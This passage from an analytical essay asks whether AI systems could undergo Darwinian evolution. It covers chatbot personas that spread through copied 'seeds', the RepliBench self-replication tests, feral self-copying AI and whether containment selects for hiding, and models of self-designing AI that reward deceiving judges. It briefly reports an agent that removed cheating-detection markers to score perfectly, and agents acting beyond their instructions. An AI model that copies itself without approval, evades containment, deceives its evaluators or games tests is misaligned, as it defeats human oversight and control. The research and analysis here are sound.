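Another way to study V is to let a model make changes without selection. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) does this with computer programs, in chains of 300 changes where every valid change becomes the starting point for the next. The experiment varies the starting program and uses 50 wordings of the instruction, which helps to show whether programs converge because of the model or because of the wording.

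To estimate S, researchers could replay each strategy with many sets of partners from its own generation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the strategies' long-run average scores have a variance of 30, and that one strategy's score varies between sets of partners with a variance of 90. A quarter of the variation in single-game scores then comes from the strategies. If the researchers average each agent's score over ten games before choosing survivors, the share rises to 77%. In the arithmetic market, S is high because agents never interact and all get the same problems, which removes this kind of luck. S is lower in the simulation by Willis and colleagues, partly by design. When a user with the lowest possible earnings meets a peer with the highest, the user copies the peer only 73% of the time, and a user with the highest earnings still copies a peer with the lowest 27% of the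 time.

The replacement rule largely determines α. In the donor game, exactly six agents leave each generation, however rich they are, so any place one agent gains is lost by another. The arithmetic market also has a fixed number of places, and agents compete fully for any vacancy, but one agent's profits cannot bankrupt another. In the market with fines, an agent that is right more than 80% of the time makes money on average. If all 20 agents did this, almost no places would become vacant, and evolution would nearly stop.

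Measuring C requires making small edits to many prompts and measuring how much each edit changes an agent's score. None of these studies did this systematically. Some prompts from the token market include the instruction "Do not write a single word", which suggests that one short sentence can have a large effect. However, the populations' averages changed over many rounds rather than in a single jump.

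### Personas that spread through copied prompts

A persona is the character that a chatbot adopts in a conversation. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a group of personas that claim to be self-aware and constantly return to spirals, recursion and awakening. Lopez went through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts, and found that many users of these personas had posted material for creating more of them. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out such a persona in someone else's chatbot. "Spores" are longer records of one persona, meant for restoring it or moving it to another company's model.

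Public posts show people sharing seeds and spores, writing guides to making them, and setting up forums where they pasted their chatbots' messages in reply to one another. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a secondary account, about 30% of cases led to some such project. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT with GPT-5, and about half of them produced a persona with the right general character, but the test was informal and had no comparison prompt. Lopez's essay is also based on accounts found by searching for them, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is.

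The claim that the personas are parasites is an inference. Lopez argues that they promote their own spread, often at their users' expense, and that this does not require intention, since biological parasites seldom intend anything. In a comment on Lopez's essay, the blogger nostalgebraist replied that users may simply believe they are helping sentient beings in trouble. That would be misguided altruism, and unlike a parasite's host, these users take part voluntarily. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) praises the essay's documentation but disputes some of its claims. *Persona Parasitology* acknowledges that the comparison with parasites is imperfect and examines what it predicts. Helpful and harmful organisms both evolve, so harm to users does not settle whether the personas can. It matters more whether new personas inherit their features from earlier ones, which is uncertain.

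Much of the evidence suggests that the personas come from the model's own tendencies. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* reports almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April, which Lopez attributes mainly to an update of GPT-4o on 27 March. Many people who receive the same update at once can get similar personas without copying anything from each other. Lopez also suspects that GPT-4o was practically the only model to produce these personas unprompted, although users could get them from almost any model if they tried. A commenter, jdp, posted a passage with similar themes that Llama 2 had generated in September 2023. Lopez says it is unclear how far the personas share a coherent ideology and how far they merely converge on the same themes.

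Copying must explain some of the rest, because a spore can carry a name, a history and a set of symbols that a second model would be very unlikely to invent. Personas can also be copied more slowly, through training data. Jan Kulveit, commenting on Lopez's essay, suggested that the personas have ancestors in earlier chatbot characters, such as Microsoft's Sydney, and that the spiral version is a fitter variant of older material. If companies train new models on text from earlier personas, part of what looks like a model's own tendency is inherited from them. Some users explicitly wanted their manifestos to influence new models in this way.

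Researchers could adapt the baseline from the negotiation experiment to test whether a seed transmits details of its source persona. They could take seeds from two unrelated personas, run each many times on one model, and do the same with a third prompt that only asks for an awakened AI. If the personas produced by the first seed resemble its source no more than those produced by the other two prompts do, the seed only triggers something the model already does. If they share details with their source that the others lack, the seed transmits those details. Repeating the test over several generations would show how long the details last.

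Even successful seeds might not sustain a population. Suppose, generously, that 30% of personas lead to a published seed and that half of all attempts with a seed work. Both figures are rough. Nearly seven people, on average, would then need to try each published seed for personas to leave an average of one successor each. GPT-4o could keep producing new personas without seeds, in which case the number of cases would be weak evidence of how well the seeds reproduce.

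| Parameter | Simulated agents | Chatbot personas |
|---|---|---|
| H | Medium; low if a model rewrites everything from a few replies | Low for seeds, perhaps medium for spores |
| V | Medium, but a few lineages can take over quickly | Medium; names and details differ more than themes |
| C | Medium, on little evidence | Medium, on very little evidence |
| S | High in the arithmetic market, medium in games with partners | Medium; a persona's appeal matters alongside the model and its users |
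| α | High, because places are limited | Low; one user's persona rarely prevents another's |
| Directedness | Researchers set the rules; variation is directed in the donor game but not in the market | Users and chatbots design some seeds, but nobody controls which ones spread |

The arithmetic market clearly meets the minimal conditions, and its control gives stronger evidence of selection than we have for most populations of AI systems. It still falls well short of the paradigm cases, because 25 rounds changed how much agents wrote and how carefully they worked but produced no complex new ability. The personas are a marginal case in the narrow sense, because many of them may have no parent. Personas that people restore from detailed spores come closer to meeting the minimal conditions, but most spores are for the user's own use, so they usually help a persona persist rather than multiply.

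## AI systems that copy themselves or design their successors

Chatbot personas spread only if people pass on their prompts, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agents reproduce only when the surrounding program calls them. AI systems could take over their own reproduction by copying themselves onto other computers without approval, or by designing the models that replace them. Unapproved copying takes away people's control over how many systems exist, though it need not produce anything new. When AI systems design new models, people may still decide which ones to run.

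### Copying without approval

Boudry and Friederich think natural selection could begin if AI systems escaped human supervision and copied themselves, but only "if there also is a source of variation". No exact copy would have a heritable advantage over another, though a million of them could still do enormous damage.

Evolution can also happen without escape. Boudry and Friederich take an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park where millions of military robots fight for control of the factory that builds them. The winners reproduce, so the robots become deadlier over the generations without leaving the park.

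AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to test the abilities a model would need to copy itself without approval. In the first results, from 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of nine groups. The models often failed identity checks and had trouble setting up copies that would keep running. The researchers concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time.

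Later that year, AISI tested newer models and found several of these abilities improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. General software skill also grew quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a success rate of over 40% on software tasks that take a person an hour, up from under 5% in late 2023.

RepliBench tests the parts of replication separately. A model that fails some of them probably can't replicate by itself, but AISI does not claim that passing them all means a model can. For example, if copying has four independent stages and a model succeeds at each 60% of the time, it completes all four only 13% of the time and needs nearly eight attempts on average to produce one copy.

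These results are also about a year older than the strongest models of 2026, so they are weak evidence about what current systems can do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI systems can act far outside their instructions, but they did not launch the new agents that joined them. OpenAI did.

### Exact copies and altered copies

The members of a hypothetical feral population would be unauthorised installations, each with a copy of the weights and the software needed to run them. An installation's parent would be the installation that created it. Parenthood would therefore be much clearer than among a provider's ordinary instances, which all start from the same stored file.

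The ratings below compare a population of exact copies with one whose members also change their own weights or software before copying themselves.

| Parameter | Exact copies | Copies that also alter themselves |
|---|---|---|
| H | High | High if changes are small, lower if a system rewrites much of itself |
| V | Low | Medium to high |
| C | Medium, but no copy tries out a change | Medium for small changes, unknown for large ones |
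| S | Low | Medium to high |
| α | Low while spare computing power lasts, high once it runs out | The same |
| Directedness | None | Systems may direct their own changes, but nobody directs selection |

V changes most. S rises with it, because how widely a system spreads can now depend on its own features as well as on where it happens to be running. H may fall, which can threaten the population. Suppose each system makes 1.4 copies on average before someone shuts it down. If the copies were exact, the population would grow by 40% per generation. If self-alteration leaves only 70% of the copies able to copy themselves again, each system has 0.98 working offspring, and the population slowly shrinks. A feral system could therefore spread faster by copying itself exactly, at least until people learned to recognise it.

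α depends on computing power and is the same for both populations. Boudry and Friederich expect feral systems to compete for computing time and money. Large models need specialised chips with a lot of memory, so they would probably run out of suitable machines much sooner than a computer virus does. Each new copy would then have to take a place that another could have used. If the systems also varied, selection might favour small ones, as it did in Tierra. A version that needs a quarter of the memory could run on many more machines, but compression might also damage the abilities it needs to copy itself.

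Exact copies, like ordinary computer viruses, don't meet the minimal conditions. Copies that alter themselves meet them if their offspring inherit some of the changes and those changes affect how well the copies spread. If computing power is scarce and the changes are small and heritable, such a population could come close to the digital organisms in Tierra and Avida.

### Does containment breed evasion?

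Müller and colleagues argue that trying to control such a population could make it harder to control. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they say that imperfect containment puts "the strongest selection pressure" on an evolving organism to get around it. They mainly compare this to antibiotics, whose widespread use favours resistant bacteria. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds the example of pests that evolve resistance to pesticides.

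To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 out of 100,000 feral systems are good at hiding. Each sweep by defenders removes half of the systems that are good at hiding and 99% of the others, and no system reproduces between sweeps.

| | Ordinary systems | Hidden systems | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 99,900 | 100 | 0.1% |
| After one sweep | 999 | 50 | 4.8% |
| After two sweeps | 10 | 25 | 71% |

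The sweeps strongly favour hiding, but they also reduce the number of hidden systems from 100 to 25. Imperfect containment can therefore select for evasion and still succeed. In this example, it fails if the hidden systems more than double between sweeps. If each surviving system became three before the next sweep, the hidden population would grow by half each time, while the ordinary one nearly vanished. Smallpox, which Boudry says is the one infectious disease humans have eradicated, disappeared even though vaccination never reached everyone.

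The containment argument therefore assumes fairly high values for several parameters. Systems must differ, now or soon, in their ability to evade control (V), and their copies must inherit that ability (H). Partial evasion must bring some benefit (C), unless a system can jump straight to a method that works. Survival must depend on evasion rather than on the luck of running on an unmonitored machine (S). The argument doesn't require a high α, but scarce computing power would strengthen it, because each removal would free a machine that a hidden system could use.

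None of this applies to exact copies. A sweep might miss some, but the survivors would be no better at hiding than the ones it caught, and a method that detects one copy should work equally well on the others.

Boudry accepts much of the argument. He thinks an accidental or deliberate release will probably happen at some point, and that completely eradicating the released systems would be very hard. But he disputes how the contest with them would end. A new computer virus may have an advantage for a while, but defenders update their protection long before it reaches every computer. Defenders have fought malware for decades without a catastrophe on the largest scale, and he expects the same of feral AI, with well-behaved AI systems helping to find the feral ones. He thinks a system could win permanently only if it improved too fast for anyone to respond, which he considers very implausible.

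This reply is compatible with high H, high S and even high α. But it assumes that V and C are low enough that useful new forms of evasion arrive no faster than defenders can respond. Malware has depended largely on people for new variants. A feral AI system that could write and test its own variants might produce useful ones much faster, although defenders with similar AI systems would also respond faster. The outcome would then depend on how quickly new forms of evasion arrive relative to how quickly defenders respond, and we can't estimate either rate from the biological comparison.

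Boudry also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey, though he acknowledges that human hunters drove several species of large animals to extinction. He thinks feral AI would face stiffer opposition than those animals offered, since it would have to compete with domesticated AI. But a population can do serious harm without winning completely. According to HUN-REN's account, an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert resources that people need. Competition with people is separate from α, which concerns competition among the systems themselves.

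A newly feral population would also start with the traits people had given it. One reader of Boudry's essay compared feral dogs with wolves, which were never domesticated. Feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but they still carry the results of earlier breeding. Müller and colleagues fear an AI accident like the outbreak of COVID-19 in Wuhan. Boudry answers that the coronavirus came from a lineage with an extremely long history of selection for spreading between hosts, which no AI system has. High fidelity of inheritance (H) would help preserve docility in a newly feral system. But if docile systems were easier to shut down, selection would work against docility in every later generation.

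Both sides would restrict self-replicating AI. HUN-REN reports that Müller and colleagues want centralised human control over reproduction to be "absolute and complete", and Boudry thinks such systems should probably be illegal. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how much evidence should come before action, and better estimates of the five parameters would not settle that question.

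### Harris's model of self-designing AI

People might keep full control of the computers and still let AI systems design their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) adapts a standard model of biological evolution to this situation.

In the biological model, each type of organism has a reproduction rate, and its offspring may mutate into other types. Mutations are random, usually small and roughly reversible, so a population can return to a type it had before. Harris replaces these mutations with a branching tree of programs. Each program proposes successors with certain probabilities, and a successor may have little in common with its parent. The process only moves forward, and no program appears twice.

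Fitness is the amount of computing power that people allocate to a program's descendants. They might base it on objective tests or on their own judgement, for example after talking to the system. People therefore control how much each program reproduces, but not what it proposes. If y_m(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, f_m its fitness and Q_nm the probability that it proposes program n, the next generation contains

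y_n(t + 1) = Σ Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

where the sum runs over all programs m. In words, each program receives computing power according to its fitness and divides it among the successors it proposes.

A program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-run success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting from one unit of each, A's line has 3 units after one generation and B's has 2. After ten generations, A's line still has 3, while B's has 1,024. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a program's descendants its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. A line with a lower exponent than its rivals eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, even if it leads at first. The Huxley-Gödel Machine similarly selects parents by their descendants' performance.

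Without further assumptions, fitness need not rise. If every program proposes exactly one successor and each successor is worse than the last, fitness falls towards zero, and selection cannot prevent this because there are no alternatives to select from. Harris finds it odd that an intelligent system would design worse successors, but notes that a temporary decline might be a necessary step towards something better.

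Harris then adds a condition called η-locking, which requires every program to have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy produces only exact copies. If there is also an upper limit to the fitness programs can reach, the population's average fitness converges on that limit.

The earlier example shows why. Suppose 1% of A's successors are locked copies with a fitness of 3. They amount to only 0.03 units after the first generation, but they triple every generation, while B's line doubles. By the twelfth generation they outnumber B's line by about 5,300 units to 4,100, and by the twentieth they make up 97% of the total. A lucky design can spread even if most of its successors are poor, as long as exact copies of it survive.

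Locking guarantees high fidelity of heredity (Godfrey-Smith's H) for part of the population, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive has a similar effect. In Harris's model, selection becomes reliable only after this kind of heredity returns, which suggests that faithful copying still matters when intelligent systems design their successors.

If heredity is weaker, so that each program has only a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can keep fluctuating, but its long-run geometric mean won't fall below η times the highest reachable fitness. If fitness has no upper limit, large numbers of very unfit programs can reappear even with locking, because a new design may be so successful that its many poor offspring temporarily outnumber all other programs.

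### When people reward deception

Rising fitness helps people only if the people judging the systems reward the right things. Harris considers systems whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving their judges. The two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive system is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts converge on their highest reachable values. If capability can bring in up to 10 units of computing power and deception up to 3, the population's fitness approaches 13 units and its systems become as deceptive as they can be.

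This conclusion depends heavily on adding the two parts and letting them vary independently. If learning to deceive takes effort away from other skills, the best honest system might earn 10 units while the best deceptive one earns 7 for ability and 2 for deception, so selection would favour the honest system. Selection would also favour honesty if evaluators caught deceptive systems and cut off their computing power. Harris's result is a warning about tests that reward appearances, but it does not establish that self-designing AI will become deceptive.

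He suggests that automated, objective tests could remove the selection for deceiving human judges, though systems might still find ways to cheat the tests. This happened in one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that researchers used to detect made-up tool use, without fixing the underlying fault. It also wouldn't be enough for nearly all programs to reach the highest fitness if one very unfit program could cause a catastrophe.

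Harris calls his model extremely simplified. Its programs don't communicate, form alliances or adjust their designs to what rivals and people are doing. They also can't combine code from different lineages, although developers of open-weight models often mix lineages.

### How much faster is directed adaptation?

Harris describes where a population ends up, but says little about how long it takes. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the speed of three kinds of evolution after a change in the environment. Selection operates in all three. In Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour stays fixed and selection changes only how common each behaviour is. Lamarckian evolution adds learning that offspring inherit. In agent-directed evolution, individuals can also generate several variants of their behaviour, decide how many to try, and keep the best.

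Their imaginary individuals choose between two actions, A and B. The environment determines which action is right in each generation, and only individuals who chose it reproduce. If A is right 60% of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members choose A. A lineage whose members all chose A would grow faster at first, but would die out the first time B was right.

Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses through imperfect behaviour its growth regret:

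regret = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Here p is the chance that A is right and f is the share of members choosing A. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Near the best behaviour, f = p, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between f and p, so closing 90% of the gap removes about 99% of the regret.

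In Lo and Zhao's main example, p changes permanently from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already has the behaviour that suits the new environment, and the rest still choose A 40% of the time. Lo and Zhao simulated how many generations the population needs to get rid of 99% of its regret.

| Kind of evolution | What has to happen | Rough estimate | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The ratio of adapted to other individuals must rise from 1:9,999 to about 9:1, at 8.4% per generation | 141 generations | 145 |
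| Lamarckian | Learning closes 10% of the remaining gap each generation | 22 | 22 |
| Agent-directed | One variant closes 25% of the gap on average, and learning then closes 10% of the rest | 6 | 6.2 |

The Darwinian delay arises mostly because adapted individuals start out rare. The model has no mutation, so if there were no adapted individuals at the start, selection would have nothing to spread. The other two kinds of evolution would still work, because individuals can improve without waiting for a better lineage to replace them.

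Each additional variant helps less than the one before. With ten variants per generation instead of one, the time falls only from 6.2 generations to 3.9. Even an unlimited number couldn't bring it below three, because no single variant in this example can close more than half the gap. Lo and Zhao also show that an agent that uses resources on each variant should stop adding them at some point, and should search less when the problem is hard.

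The ranking depends on the assumed rates. If learning closed only 1% of the gap per generation, learning alone would take about 229 generations, and Darwinian selection would be faster. Part of the agent-directed advantage also comes from assuming that every variant moves in the right direction and that an outside evaluator always identifies the best one. The comparison shows how much good search and good evaluation would help, but not whether AI systems have either. It also counts generations rather than days, so a population with much longer generations could lose its advantage.

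Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator the wrong target. Learning and search now produce the behaviour the evaluator rewards, and having more variants only speeds this up. If the best behaviour is choosing A 60% of the time but the evaluator rewards 55%, the agents settle at 55% and appear to have succeeded. The small lineage that stayed at 60% has an advantage of only about 0.5% per generation. By the same kind of rough calculation, it would need about 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population.

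Selection eventually corrects the evaluator's mistake here, but only because Lo and Zhao define the best behaviour as the one that reproduces most. If people wanted something that didn't help systems reproduce, selection would not tend to restore it.

### Does foresight end selection?

Boudry and Friederich would count agent-directed evolution as a move away from the paradigm. They argue that even AI systems outside human control would probably plan their own improvements, and that this would be no more blind than breeding by people. They also suggest that superintelligent systems would have no reason to submit to a process as clumsy as natural selection. In HUN-REN's account, the same abilities are a reason for greater alarm, because systems that inherit acquired traits and redesign themselves could evolve much faster than organisms do. The two positions are compatible, because adaptation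 can speed up while selection accounts for less of it.

The models support Boudry and Friederich on this point. In Lo and Zhao's Lamarckian and agent-directed cases, selection weakens as learning makes the lineages more alike and leaves less variation to select from. When successors can differ from their parents in large, planned ways, most of the improvement may happen in the design of each new system. A paradigm case needs selection to build complex adaptations through many small steps, but a competent designer could skip those steps.

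But planning within a lineage does not control how lineages grow relative to one another. Suppose there are 100 self-designing lineages of equal size, all equally good at building successors that carry out their own aims. Half of them use all the computing power they earn to run successors, and the other half use 10% of it for something else. After 20 generations, the second half would make up about 11% of the population. Although every system planned its successors carefully, the population would have shifted, without anyone intending it, towards aims that favour expansion.

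For this to happen, successors need to inherit only their designers' aims, so H could be high for aims and low for everything else. The outcome also depends on α. If computing power were plentiful, the second half would still grow, though its share would fall. If the supply were fixed, it would shrink until it disappeared. Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition can have results that none of the competitors intended, and the same reasoning applies to competing AI designers. The designers would escape selection entirely only if they coordinated or one of them controlled all the computing power.

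Foresight therefore makes the population less like a paradigm Darwinian population, but it may still meet the minimal conditions. The table lists the assumed values for each model.

| Parameter | Harris's model | Lo and Zhao's agent-directed model |
|---|---|---|
| H | Anything from low to high, but high for locked copies | High, including for acquired improvements |
| V | Potentially high, since new designs never run out | Low between lineages, with new variants in each generation |
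| C | Unspecified, because successors can make large leaps | High, with a single smooth peak |
| S | High, because fitness depends on the program | High, because all lineages face the same environment |
| α | Unspecified, because the model follows shares of the population | Low, because lineages grow without taking each other's places |
| Directedness | Programs design variants and people set fitness | Agents search, an evaluator judges variants, and the environment selects lineages |

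### How close is current practice?

Current practice does not yet closely match either model. Harris describes AI systems' role in designing the next generation as substantial and growing, but people still control the computing power and decide which proposed systems to run.

The more an older model contributes to the research behind a newer one, the more plausible it is to call it a parent. But even if the older model leads the project, the new one may be quite unlike it. To measure H, researchers would have to check whether distinctive features of the older model reappear in the new one more often than they would if people or a different model had led the work.

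An AI system that leads research is also not necessarily designing its successor, since some projects may never affect the next model. In Harris's model, programs propose complete successors and people decide only how much computing power each proposal gets. When engineers help design a successor and many instances of one model contribute to it, no instance gains offspring at another's expense. Even if AI systems led all research, there would be little selection among AI designers unless different systems proposed rival successors and the better proposals received more computing power.
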